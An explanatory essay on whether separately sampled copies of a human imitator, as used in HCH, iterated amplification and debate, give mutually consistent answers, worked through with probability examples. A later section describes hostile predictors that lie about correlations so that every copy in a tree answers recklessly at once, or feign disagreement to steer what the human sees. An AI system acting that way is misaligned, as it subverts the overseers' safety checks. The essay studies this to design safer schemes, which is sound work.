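# Consistency between separately sampled copies of a human imitator

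## How one imitated human comes to be asked many questions separately

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their operators intend, an imitator is a model that takes a question and returns a sample from its prediction of how one particular human would answer. Imitators appeal to alignment researchers because a system that does only what a trusted person would have done seems unlikely to do anything terrible. But it also seems unlikely to do anything the person could not. Several proposals try to overcome this limit by splitting a hard question into many small ones and making a separate call for each. Each call puts one question to a fresh copy of the imitator, which has no memory of any other call.

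The copies' answers can contradict one another even when each copy answers as the human plausibly would. A definition that specifies the right answer to each question on its own doesn't determine how the answers relate to one another.

### Why an imitator returns a distribution

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the task as a series of rounds. In each round, the system receives a question x in ordinary language and has to produce an answer y like one a particular human would give. It learns from earlier questions paired with that human's answers.

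There is usually no single y to aim at, for two different reasons. People vary, so the same person may answer differently on another day. The system also knows the person only through a limited corpus, and even someone with entirely settled opinions leaves it guessing about many of them. Averaging over the possibilities does not help. Researchers at Microsoft make this point about agents that copy human behaviour: a model that minimises mean squared error learns the average of everything in its data, and the average may be something nobody does. (If half the drivers pass a tree on the left and half on the right, the average driver hits the tree.)

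So the imitator has to assign probabilities to a range of answers. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, a page from a wiki that carried much early alignment writing, describes one way to train this. The imitator outputs a distribution, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the human's actual answer. Suppose the human picks tea 70% of the time and coffee 30%. An imitator that reports exactly those probabilities scores about −0.61 on average, using natural logarithms. One that reports 99% for tea averages about −1.39, because it scores very low whenever the human picks coffee. The page's alternative is an adversarial set-up, in which a second model tries to tell the imitator's answer from the human's. Both methods, as Arbital describes them, evaluate one answer to one question, without checking whether it is consistent with other answers.

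### HCH, and a tree of seven calls

The best-known definition that calls for many copies of one human comes from Paul Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH*, published in January 2016. It imagines a man named Hugh who has access to a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had access to the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", a recursive acronym that Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested. Christiano offered HCH as the best precise specification he had of a human's enlightened judgment, but granted that it had plenty of problems.

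*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the comparison of two designs for a city's transit system as its example of a question that one person cannot judge well unaided, and its sketch of the comparison has 26 subquestions. The toy version below has seven calls and uses invented figures, in millions.

| Call | Who asks | Question | Answer |
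|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the user | Which design costs less over 30 years? | A |
| 2 | call 1 | What does design A cost in total? | 700 |
| 3 | call 1 | What does design B cost in total? | 710 |
| 4 | call 2 | What does it cost to build A? | 400 |
| 5 | call 2 | What does it cost to maintain A for 30 years? | 300 |
| 6 | call 3 | What does it cost to build B? | 440 |
| 7 | call 3 | What does it cost to maintain B for 30 years? | 270 |

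The copy in call 1 never sees a maintenance budget. It sees two totals and picks the smaller.

Now suppose that the copy in call 7 follows another accepted convention and discounts future spending at 3% a year. B's maintenance of 9 million a year then comes to about 176 million instead of 270 million, call 3 returns 616 million, and call 1 picks B. If call 5 had also discounted, A's total would have been about 596 million, and call 1 would have picked A. A is therefore cheaper whether or not future spending is discounted, and call 1 picks B because call 7 discounted and call 5 did not. Nobody could find the mistake by inspecting either call alone, since both answers are sensible and come from the same man.

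The copies are deliberately isolated from each other. Ought (2018), a non-profit that worked on this kind of decomposed reasoning with human participants, gives each question its own workspace, where a user can take notes, reply or ask subquestions. Every subquestion goes to a different user, who sees only what is included in the question and might have 15 minutes to work on it. Short, isolated steps guarantee that no hidden state builds up, which makes the steps easier to record and later to imitate. A shared understanding of what "cost" means is one kind of hidden state, so this arrangement removes it too.

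### Amplification as the version one can train

Nobody can run HCH, because the tree has no bottom and no perfect imitation of Hugh exists. Christiano's realisable variant, HCHᴾ, replaces the perfect imitation with a prediction algorithm P. HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what the human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. A comment under Christiano's post describes this as a sequence of levels. Level 0 is P's learned prediction of the human's own output, and each further level takes another round of training on the level below. The full HCHᴾ is the limit of this sequence, so even this variant can only be approximated.

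Amplification is the step that builds a stronger question-answerer by letting a human or imitator delegate subquestions to many copies of a model. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for a human H working with several copies of the current model X, and their training loop goes as follows:

- H receives a question Q and names a useful subquestion, a copy of X answers it, and after a fixed number of such exchanges H answers Q.
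- A second model, H′, learns from the transcripts to make H's moves, namely which subquestion to ask next and what to conclude.
- H′ and the copies of X then answer fresh questions without the human.
- X trains on those questions and answers until it can produce in one go what the whole team produced.

X answers at random at first, so H has to answer questions without useful help from it. X then learns the easy answers, H uses them to give slightly better ones, and X learns those in turn. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H.

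The experiments in the 2018 paper covered five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, with a hand-written program in place of H. The model needed tens of thousands of decompositions to learn these tasks, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. This result is encouraging for the training loop but provides little evidence about conflicting judgment calls, because every question in these tasks has a correct answer that does not depend on anyone's conventions. Errors still produced contradictions, and the program returned a "?" whenever the answers to its subquestions were inconsistent or inconclusive. The model's architecture also let it process many questions in one batch while preventing any interaction between them, because the questions should be independent.

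The assumption seems less safe for a more human task. Ajeya Cotra's explainer, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes a person building a superhuman personal assistant by having one copy of the model schedule the client's recurring meetings, another order the client's lunch, and another balance the client's budget. The copies handling lunch and the budget should share some idea of what the client is willing to spend.

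The approach is still current. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) lists iterated amplification among the methods for supervising AI systems stronger than their overseers. Outside alignment, the survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) treats splitting a problem into subproblems as a general way to run language models. The survey warns that a model may split the problem badly, by skipping a necessary subtask or adding an irrelevant one, but the transit tree went wrong even though the problem was split well.

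### Marginal and joint distributions

In probability theory, the marginal distribution of an answer gives the probability of each possible answer to one question taken alone. The joint distribution gives the probability of each combination of answers to several questions, and this is what is missing. We can calculate the marginals from the joint distribution by adding up the probabilities of combinations, but we can't recover the joint distribution from the marginals, because many joint distributions share the same marginals.

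Jessica Taylor, first author of the 2016 agenda, gives an example with two questions, a and b. The human answers 0 to one and 1 to the other, but the AI does not know which is which. The best it can do on each question alone is to give 0 and 1 equal odds. Suppose a procedure then asks both questions and adds the answers.

| Answer to a | Answer to b | Sum | Probability for the real human, given what the AI knows | Probability with two separate calls |
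|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

The true sum is always 1. Separate calls give 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so half the time they give a total that the human never would. The imitator's marginal probabilities are as good as its evidence allows, and the AI has enough information to conclude that the sum is 1. But that information is about how the two answers relate, so it doesn't help the AI predict either answer in a separate call.

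The same gap helps explain why Christiano's definition came with a warning that HCHᴾ is quite different from P's prediction of HCH. P can output 1 if it predicts the outcome of the whole computation at once, but a computation made of separate predictions by P returns 0 or 2 half the time. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to be a worse predictor but easier to implement.

Separate samples can be inconsistent even when they answer the same question. In Taylor's other example, the AI does not know the favourite colour of a man named Bob, and a procedure asks for it twice and checks whether the answers match. Suppose, for illustration, that the imitator gives blue a probability of 0.6, green 0.3 and red 0.1. Two separate calls then agree with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, so the check fails more often than it succeeds, although the real Bob has a favourite colour and would pass every time. Ought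 planned to save labour by storing the action a person took in each context and reusing it whenever the identical context came up again. Such a store would also make the two answers about Bob match. It would not help if the second question asked what colour Bob would like his bicycle, because the context would no longer be identical.

However, if Bob names a colour on a whim each time, two different answers imitate him faithfully. The marginal is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 whether his answer varies or is always the same and the AI is unsure what it is, so we can't use the marginal to tell these cases apart.

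### What a hundred calls do

Even odds are rare, and an imitator that knows its human well will be nearly sure of most things. Suppose that each call adopts the usual version of a convention, like the one that spoiled the transit comparison, with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all n calls do so is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for 10 calls, just under 50% for 69, 37% for 100, and 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. Even a small tree can have over 100 calls. If every copy asks three subquestions, the first four levels below the root contain 120. For 100 calls to agree 99% of the time, each would have to follow the usual convention with a probability of about 0.9999.

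The number of contradictory pairs grows even faster. A hundred calls form 4,950 pairs, and two calls differ with probability 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198, so the expected number of contradictory pairs is about 98. On average only one call in the hundred departs from the usual convention, but it contradicts nearly all the others. A realistic task also leaves more than one convention open. If there are five, each independently followed with the same 99% probability, the chance that all 100 calls follow the usual version of all five is under 1%. Many of these contradictions will be harmless, since answers from distant branches may never be combined in a way that depends on the convention.

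If a single draw set the convention for the whole tree, all 100 calls would always agree, on the usual version with probability 0.99 and on the other with probability 0.01. Each call would still have the same marginal distribution, so the marginals alone do not imply that the calls will ever disagree.

There are three main views on what to do about inconsistency between separately sampled answers. Taylor argues that independent draws are enough, because a system could hardly learn the right dependencies anyway and a person should be able to work with copies of himself whose temperaments differ a little. Another view is that all the answers should come from one shared draw, so that the AI uses the same guess in every call about whatever it doesn't know about the human. The third is to leave the sampling unchanged and use the procedure that asks the questions to keep the answers consistent,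 which it can do by writing the convention into each question or checking the answers against one another.

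## Which joint distributions a definition could require

Whether two separately sampled answers should match depends on the source of the uncertainty. The human's answers may vary, as when Bob picks colours on a whim, or the AI may not know what the human is like. A definition that covers many calls has to specify how to treat both kinds of uncertainty, and there are at least four ways to do so.

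### Noise and ignorance

Statisticians call the two kinds aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is random variation in the thing being predicted, here in what a human says from one moment to the next. Epistemic uncertainty is the predictor's lack of information, here about what the human is like. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with a model asked for digit 5641 of π. The model could give the reply "That is 7" the same low probability because it hasn't learned the digit, or because it has learned the digit but there are many other ways to phrase the answer.

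*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) represents the two sources as two random numbers that the model takes as inputs along with the question. One number selects a hypothesis about how the world works from those the data have not ruled out, and the other supplies the noise. The prediction for a single question averages over both numbers and so mixes the two sources. This formulation is useful here because three of the four candidates below differ only in which of the two numbers they redraw for each call.

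Textbooks usually define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) points out that removing some of it requires a different kind of data. A thousand more of Hugh's answers about transport may reveal very little about his views on schools. A practical imitator will probably always lack some information about its human, so the definition can't assume complete information.

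### How often people contradict themselves

Human choices are noisy. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked people the same question about which of two lotteries they preferred three times. When other questions separated the repetitions, 90% of participants gave different answers to the same question. In another part of the experiment, where the repetitions came in a row and participants knew about them in advance, 71% still varied their choices. Almost all of this variation occurred on "hard" questions, where neither lottery was clearly better.

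Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, found the same pattern in moral judgments. They asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, participants chose their usual patient about 99% of the time in cases where nearly everybody agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time in controversial ones. (Somebody who makes his usual choice 86% of the time will agree with himself on two given occasions only about 76% of the time, since 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76.)

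Broader surveys give similar figures. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues gave 1,052 American adults the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart, and their answers matched 79.5% of the time. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building imitations of individual people, reports an average retest accuracy of 81.72%, on a measure that gives partial credit for close numerical answers.

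So a faithful imitator should sometimes change its answers too, mostly on judgment calls. It is less clear how much of this variation should appear between two copies of the same person. A mood or an opinion can change in two weeks, and Park and colleagues list drift among the possible causes of inconsistent answers. "A copy of Hugh" could mean Hugh as he was at nine o'clock on one particular Monday, or Hugh on a random day. If every call starts from that Monday, all the copies share the same mood, and their answers can differ only because of noise that arises while they think. If every call starts from a random day, his mood varies as well. The retest studies measure something closer to this second case.

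### Why ignorance makes answers correlated

Suppose the AI knows everything about Hugh's state on Monday. The copies can't communicate, so given that state, the AI can learn nothing more about one copy's answer from another's. The answers differ only through momentary noise, and independent draws match their joint distribution exactly.

An AI that knows Hugh less well should treat the same copies' answers as correlated, because each answer is evidence about Hugh. If one copy discounts future spending, the AI should think the others are more likely to do so. The correlation would disappear if the AI learned what Hugh is like.

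Johnson and colleagues use this effect to measure how much of a model's uncertainty comes from missing information. They train the model on pairs of independent answers to the same question and let it see one answer while it predicts the other. If the model already predicts the true distribution of answers, seeing one answer doesn't improve its prediction of the other. Their measure, the pair covariance, is the probability the model gives to a pair of answers minus the product of the two separate probabilities. If Bob picks a colour at random each time and says blue 60% of the time, the probability of blue twice is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the covariance is zero. If Bob has a settled favourite and the model is 60% confident that it is blue, the probability of blue twice is 0.6 and the covariance is 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.24. The method needs pairs because one answer per question can't distinguish these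 two cases without further assumptions.

The difference grows quickly with the number of answers. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) compares two agents that both give each toss of a coin a two-thirds chance of landing heads. The first believes that the coin is biased and lands heads two times in three. The second believes that the coin always lands the same way, and is two-thirds confident that it always lands heads. The first agent gives ten tails in a row a chance of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives it a chance of 1 in 3.

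### Independent draws

In the formulas that follow, x₁, …, xₙ are the questions and y₁, …, yₙ are the answers. The symbol θ stands for everything about the human that stays the same across calls, and P(θ) is the AI's probability that he is like that. A person with traits θ answers y to question x with probability p(y | x, θ), which allows for momentary noise. The marginal for one question averages over the people he might be:

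q(y | x) = Σ_θ P(θ) p(y | x, θ)

The test case is again the sum of the answers to a and b, where the human says 0 to one question and 1 to the other. There are two possible people, each with probability 0.5. To see the effect of noise, we can add a variant in which the human gives the opposite of his normal answer 10% of the time, independently in each call.

Independent draws multiply the marginals:

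P(y₁, …, yₙ) = q(y₁ | x₁) × … × q(yₙ | xₙ)

Every call in effect draws a new possible person as well as new noise, even when a question is repeated or paraphrased. This preserves the marginals by construction. The sum is 0 or 2 half the time, with or without slips, because each marginal is 50/50 either way.

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, object that multiplying the marginals treats ignorance as if it were noise. In their example, a network gives a drawing a 50% chance of being labeled "rabbit" and a 50% chance of "duck". People may disagree about the drawing, or the network may have been trained on too few labels and would predict a single animal if trained on more. The product gives each of the four possible pairs of labels a probability of 0.25 in both cases, but if everyone sees the same animal, the two labels should always match.

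### A fixed person

Here the AI draws one possible person for all the calls, and each call adds its own noise:

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = Σ_θ P(θ) × p(y₁ | x₁, θ) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, θ)

The calls are independent once θ is fixed, and averaging over θ makes them correlated. Osband and colleagues use the same form for their networks, with a random index in place of θ. The ignorant AI above should also assign this joint distribution to exact copies of Hugh. Summing over the possible values of all the other answers shows that each answer's marginal distribution is still q(y | x).

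The sum is now always 1 if the human never slips. With slips, it is 1 when both calls are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and it is 0 or 2 with probability 0.09 each. Asking question a twice also gives matching answers 82% of the time. This candidate therefore allows contradictions, as long as the human would contradict himself equally often. A paraphrase goes to the same person, so the answer should change only if he slips or the new wording would make a difference to him.

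De Finetti's theorem, which Osband and colleagues cite, also gives a mathematical reason to expect this form. It applies to sequences that could go on forever and whose joint probability doesn't depend on the order of the observations. Any such sequence behaves like independent draws once some hidden quantity is fixed. If the order of Bob's answers to one repeated question carries no information, some θ must fit, even if nobody can say what it describes.

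### A fixed answer function

A stricter definition draws a complete assignment of answers to questions. Let f be a function that gives every possible question one answer, and let F(f) be the probability of drawing that function:

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = Σ_f F(f) × 1[f(x₁) = y₁, …, f(xₙ) = yₙ]

The last factor is 1 if f gives these answers and 0 otherwise. A repeated question therefore always gets the same answer, even if the real human would have changed his mind. F preserves the marginals if it gives the event f(x) = y probability q(y | x) for every question. Bob then still says blue 60% of the time across separate draws of f, but his answer never changes within one draw.

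Under this candidate, F's answers to different questions could be independent, and then two paraphrases would match no more often than under independent draws. The sum would be 0 or 2 half the time, as before. A store of past answers that looks them up by exact wording, like the one Ought planned, has this weakness if nothing else links the answers. For the sum to always be 1, F's answers to both questions have to come from the same possible person. If that person slips 10% of the time, the sum is 1 with probability 0.82, the same as for a fixed person, but the slips are now permanent, so if f contains a slip on question a, everyone who asks a gets the wrong answer.

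Independent sampling means drawing both random numbers again for every call. Fixing the person means drawing the number that represents ignorance once and drawing the noise again for every call. Fixing an answer function that comes from one person means drawing the number that represents ignorance once, drawing the noise once for each question, and reusing that noise whenever the question is repeated.

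### One sitting

In the last candidate the questions come in sequence, and each answer takes account of the earlier ones:

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = q(y₁ | x₁) × q(y₂ | x₂, x₁, y₁) × … × q(yₙ | xₙ, x₁, y₁, …, xₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁)

The formula alone barely constrains the joint distribution, because the chain rule of probability lets us write any joint distribution as a product of conditionals. We also need to specify who knows about the earlier answers.

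If only the AI knows about the earlier answers and uses them as evidence about the human, the joint distribution is again that of a fixed person. Johnson and colleagues factor their pairs of answers this way. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) describes ignorance about a person as uncertainty about the answers he has not given yet, given the ones he has. On that view, a model could sample from the fixed-person distribution without an explicit list of traits, just by conditioning each new answer on the earlier ones. It could not do this if the calls were isolated.

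In a true single sitting, the human remembers his earlier answers, so he can recognise a paraphrase and notice when he has just used a different convention. The sum is 1 as long as he doesn't slip, and if he does, he may catch the mistake.

Even so, memory doesn't guarantee consistency, as the 71% who varied their choices in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment show. The economists considered whether people do this because their preferences change with things like mood, because they have stable preferences but fail to choose the best option, or because they want to vary their choices. Most of those who varied their choices when a question was repeated in a row said that they did so deliberately, often to hedge, and 29% of all participants paid a small fee at least once to let a coin flip decide. Hedging makes some sense for lotteries, where the experimenters paid out only one randomly selected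 choice. A man estimating the same maintenance cost twice has much less reason to hedge, so the share of people who vary their answers to factual questions could be far lower.

The bigger problem is that memory can change the marginals. Suppose a man gives to charity half the time when one collector calls. When two call on the same afternoon, he gives to the second 20% of the time if he gave to the first, and 60% of the time if he refused. Overall he gives to the second collector 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 40% of the time, compared with 50% if that collector had called alone. These figures are invented, but any effect of question order can change the marginals of the answers after the first.

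| Candidate | Sum of a and b, no slips | Question a asked twice, 10% slips | Paraphrase | Marginals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0, 1 or 2 | Same answer 50% of the time | Fresh draw | Preserved |
| Fixed person | Always 1 | Same answer 82% of the time | Same person, fresh noise | Preserved |
| Fixed answer function | Always 1 if f comes from one person | Always the same answer | May differ | Preserved if F has the right marginals |
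| One sitting | Always 1 | Depends on whether he notices | He can recognise it | Only the first answer is safe |

### Measuring the dependence

Total correlation measures how far a joint distribution is from independence. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the joint distribution and the product of its marginals:

TC = Σ P(y₁, …, yₙ) log₂ [P(y₁, …, yₙ) / (P(y₁) × … × P(yₙ))]

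The sum runs over all combinations of answers, and the base-2 logarithm gives a result in bits. For questions a and b without slips, the human's joint distribution gives two combinations a probability of 0.5 each, while the product of the marginals gives them 0.25 each. The total correlation is 0.5 × log₂ 2 + 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Each answer alone has one bit of uncertainty, and so does the pair, because the first answer determines the second. Independent draws have a total correlation of zero. A fixed person who slips 10% of the time has a total correlation of about 0.32 bits, so slips at that rate remove about two thirds of the dependence.

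Suppose we scored an imitator in training by the logarithm of the probability it gave to a whole set of answers. Total correlation is also the number of bits it would lose on average by multiplying correct marginals instead of using the correct joint distribution. Scoring one answer at a time can't reveal this loss. Osband and colleagues prove that in some decision problems, a model with almost perfect marginal scores leads to choices no better than random guessing. They also prove that a model with a good enough joint score leads to near-optimal choices in any decision problem. The first result shows only that bad cases exist, not how often a tree of subquestions would be one of them.

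The dependence between calls can be large even when each call is nearly certain. Suppose each of 100 calls follows the usual version of a convention with probability 0.99. The uncertainty about which version a single call follows is then about 0.08 bits. If one draw determines the version for all 100 calls, their total correlation is 99 times that, or about 8 bits.

A high total correlation doesn't mean the answers are consistent. Someone who answers yes or no at random the first time and gives the opposite answer the second time also scores one bit.

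### Why the likeliest answer does not give consistency

If each call returns its single most probable answer instead of a random draw, repeated answers will match, but the calls can together produce a combination of answers that no possible human would give.

Suppose that Bob's favourite colour is red, green or blue, and the AI thinks that each is equally likely. Three separate calls contain the questions "Is it red?", "Is it green?" and "Is it blue?" In each call the probability of "no" is two thirds, so the most likely answer is "no" all three times. But Bob's favourite is one of the three colours, so he could not truthfully answer "no" to every question. Independent draws do better, since they give exactly one "yes" with probability 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/9, or about 44%. If all three calls imitate the same fixed person, there is exactly one "yes" every time.

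The rule defines a fixed answer function, but no possible Bob would give that combination of answers. It also changes the marginals by raising the probability of "no" from two thirds to one. Choosing the most likely combination of answers would avoid the contradiction, but that requires the joint distribution.

Agreement between repeated runs is therefore weak evidence that an imitator is consistent, since the three noes would be the same in every run. An imitator's answers can also fit together too well. Park and colleagues found that imitations exaggerate the correlations between answers to different survey questions, and that interview and survey data closed only 60% of the gap between real people and imitations built from demographics alone. These correlations are across a population, so they don't directly test how one imitated person's answers fit together, but they suggest that more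 correlation is not always better.

### How published models treat a repeated question

The clearest formal definitions come from theoretical work on debate, in which two AI systems argue about a claim and a human judges. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note that all earlier debate theory models human judgment as a black-box oracle, which anyone can query but nobody can look inside. Their own oracle is a function that takes a string of bits and returns a single bit. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition.

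These oracles are fixed answer functions, because a function always gives the same answer to the same query. A paraphrase is a different string, so neither definition requires it to get the same answer. Both papers describe human judgment as fuzzy, but they deal with this by accepting only arguments whose conclusions do not depend too delicately on their individual parts. One debater in the 2025 protocol assigns probabilities to claims, but these express uncertainty about an answer that is already fixed.

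Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, consider both a deterministic oracle and a stochastic one, whose response to each query is an independent random bit. Their protocol relies on repeated queries giving fresh draws. In one example, a debater claims that a human would find a clear flaw in a study of caffeine and learning with probability ¾. If the other debater disputes this, human raters are asked, and the first debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to ¾. If the oracle were a fixed answer function, every repetition would return the same bit, and an honest estimate of ¾ would look badly wrong.

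The stochastic oracle's probabilities are fixed, so its answers are random, but the model includes no uncertainty about what the human is like. Drawing answers independently is therefore the same as drawing them from one fixed person. The 2023 paper leaves open what would happen if the oracle were wrong about some subset of queries, an error that repeating those queries would not average out.

A similar assumption is common in work on language models. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Rautenberg and Schippkus, 2026) assumes that calls in fresh context windows are independent samples from a fixed distribution. If one call is right with probability p, the chance that N calls are all wrong is then (1 − p)ᴺ. In the paper's tests with a small language model on three word-extraction tasks, failures became rarer with repetition at the predicted rate.

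When a model's weights and prompt are fixed, its sampled answers are roughly independent, each correct with the same probability p. Someone who doesn't know p should still treat the calls as correlated, because twenty wrong answers in a row suggest that p is low and that the next answer will be wrong too. Calls to an imitator that runs on such a model are also independent given the weights, so they will share a guess about Hugh only if the model already gives that guess a probability near 1 or if someone adds a mechanism that links the calls.

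## The case for independent draws

Taylor gives some mathematical support for her claim that an AI could hardly learn the right dependencies. Her claim that a person could work with near-copies of himself is mostly a judgment.

### Learning from untrusted experts

Taylor begins with a single call and asks how well we should expect an AI of limited ability to predict a human. She writes H for the real human, treated as a function from questions to probability distributions over answers, and Ĥ for the AI's imitation of him. Her short answer is that for any question, Ĥ should be within some small error ε of a pretty good prediction.

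To justify this she imagines K experts. Each has a complete probability distribution over what H might be like, which covers how H would answer each question and how the answers to different questions are related. One expert is correct, meaning that H is a random draw from its distribution. Nobody knows which one, and the others may be arbitrarily bad. An earlier proposal for the same problem, *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, explicitly allows for experts that are hostile rather than merely wrong.

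Questions arrive one at a time, and the learner handles each as follows:

- It asks every expert that has done well so far for a prediction.
- If these predictions are all within ε of each other, it outputs one of them.
- If they aren't, it abstains, asks the human, and scores the experts on his answer.

This is an example of KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". If ε is 0.05 and the surviving experts give Hugh a 70%, 72% and 73% chance of saying yes, the learner can answer without asking him. If one of them gives 95%, the learner has to ask Hugh. A hostile expert can therefore cause a question to be sent to Hugh, but as long as the correct expert is among the survivors, every prediction the learner outputs is within ε of that expert's.

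Christiano had suggested actively looking for questions on which the predictors disagree. The earlier proposal contains an objection to this: a hostile predictor could disagree on purpose about some weird question and so choose what the human reads. In that proposal, the learner mostly waits for questions to come up on their own. It can search for disagreements only weakly, without looking inside the predictors or trying a huge number of possibilities. Taylor assumes that the system searches until no question makes the learner abstain, and then freezes the learner so that Ĥ stops changing. These two requirements conflict, because a weak search can't establish that no such question remains.

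### What abstaining costs

The number of abstentions grows roughly as K/ε². The 1/ε² also appears in coin tossing, where it takes about that many tosses to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability 0.5 + ε. With 100 experts, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, K/ε² gives 40,000 abstentions for an ε of 0.05 and a million for an ε of 0.01. Each abstention is a question that a real person has to answer, and at one a day, 40,000 questions would take Hugh about 110 years.

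The factor of K arises because each bad expert can make its mistake on a different question. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives an extreme case, in which exactly one of 2ⁿ possible inputs has the answer yes. A learner that must be certain before it predicts may have to see 2ⁿ − 1 examples, which is over a million when n is 20, whereas a learner allowed one mistake would predict no every time.

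The guarantee also depends on having a correct expert. KWIK learning assumes that some hypothesis in the learner's collection is within a known distance of the truth. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) states this assumption and then relaxes it. Nobody has a correct model of Hugh to put in the collection. It is also hard to prove that KWIK learning works for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors, according to *reliable prediction*, which explains the method for 100 experts.

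Taylor called these assumptions "pretty sketchy" from the start, and in a later note she extended the doubt to the idea of getting within ε of a good prediction. Besides the number of questions, the argument depends on experts making the best possible use of their evidence, which no reasoner with limited computing power can do. A hostile expert might devote all its computing power to questions about transport. If those questions happened to determine which experts survive, the system would discard an honest expert that had spread its effort evenly and keep the hostile one. Taylor doesn't know what kind of analysis could fix this.

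Her note lowers confidence in imitators generally, but it doesn't support the case for linked answers. A learner that can't reliably predict one answer is unlikely to do better when it also has to predict how the answers relate to each other.

### Wrong correlations pass every single-question test

In the earlier example, the human answers 0 to one of the questions a and b and 1 to the other. The correct expert gives 0 and 1 a probability of 0.5 each on either question and predicts that the two answers will differ. A second expert, the impostor, gives the same probabilities on each question but treats the two answers as independent. If the learner asks only one of the questions, both experts get the same score.

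Asking both questions does provide evidence. The correct expert gave the pair of answers a probability of 0.5 and the impostor gave it 0.25, so the result favours the correct expert by 2 to 1. Ten unrelated pairs would favour it by about 1,000 to 1. But there is only one Hugh, and once he has answered a and b, the AI has both answers and no longer needs the correlation between them. It still needs the correlations among questions that nobody has asked him, and an expert that has been right about every pair so far can be wrong about those.

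Taylor accepts that longer experiments could prove an expert wrong, but she objects that they require more resources and still don't help much with large collections of calls, where correlations among many answers matter. She says she has basically given up on using untrusted experts to predict large computations, because an expert has too much room to interfere by changing the correlations.

A hostile expert could exploit that freedom by lying about the correlations. Suppose a tree contains 100 copies of Hugh, and the correct expert gives each copy an independent 1% chance of a reckless answer. The hostile expert also says 1% for every question, but in its joint distribution the reckless answers all occur together. In one run out of a hundred, a system that trusted this joint distribution would produce a tree in which every copy was reckless. Under independent draws, the chance of that is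 1 in 10²⁰⁰. The system couldn't tell the two experts apart by testing single questions. If it always draws independently, it uses only the marginals, which it can test, so a hostile expert gains nothing by lying about the correlations.

### The even-number example

There is no general limit on how long an experiment may need to be. Suppose the AI knows only that the number of yeses among the answers to n yes-or-no questions is even. Half of the 2ⁿ combinations satisfy this rule, so each of those has probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With three questions, the permitted combinations are yes-yes-no, yes-no-yes, no-yes-yes and no-no-no, each with probability ¼.

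For any answers to n − 1 of the questions, exactly one answer to the remaining question makes the number of yeses even. Each combination of n − 1 answers therefore has probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, as it would with n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. So any group of n − 1 or fewer answers looks perfectly independent. Someone who asked only 99 of 100 questions would find no sign of the rule.

Independent draws break the rule that the number of yeses must be even half the time, because whatever the count after the first n − 1 draws, the last draw has a 50% chance of making it even. The total correlation among answers that follow the rule is one bit for any n, because the answers have n bits of uncertainty separately and n − 1 together.

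The rule is easy to find if someone asks all n questions. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) has language models predict a person's answer to one question from his answers to all the others. A predictor that used the rule would get the missing answer right every time, while one that treated the answers as independent would be right half the time. But experiments may have to be short. If there are 100 questions and each experiment can include only ten, there are about 17 trillion possible groups of ten, and a hostile expert could hide a rule in any of them.

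But this is a worst case, and a human who makes mistakes would barely follow such a rule. If Hugh's settled answers obey it and he slips on each question 10% of the time, the number of yeses stays even only when the number of slips is even. This happens with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2, which is 76% for three questions, 55% for ten, and almost 50% for a hundred. A single rule of this kind therefore weakens as it covers more questions and becomes harder to detect. Many overlapping rules can withstand slips, as they do in error-correcting codes, but there is little reason to expect a person's opinions to be structured that way.

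### A collaboration of clones

Taylor uses g for any computation that uses a human's answers to questions. She has given up on predicting g(H), the result with the real human, but running g(Ĥ), the same computation with the imitator, is easy.

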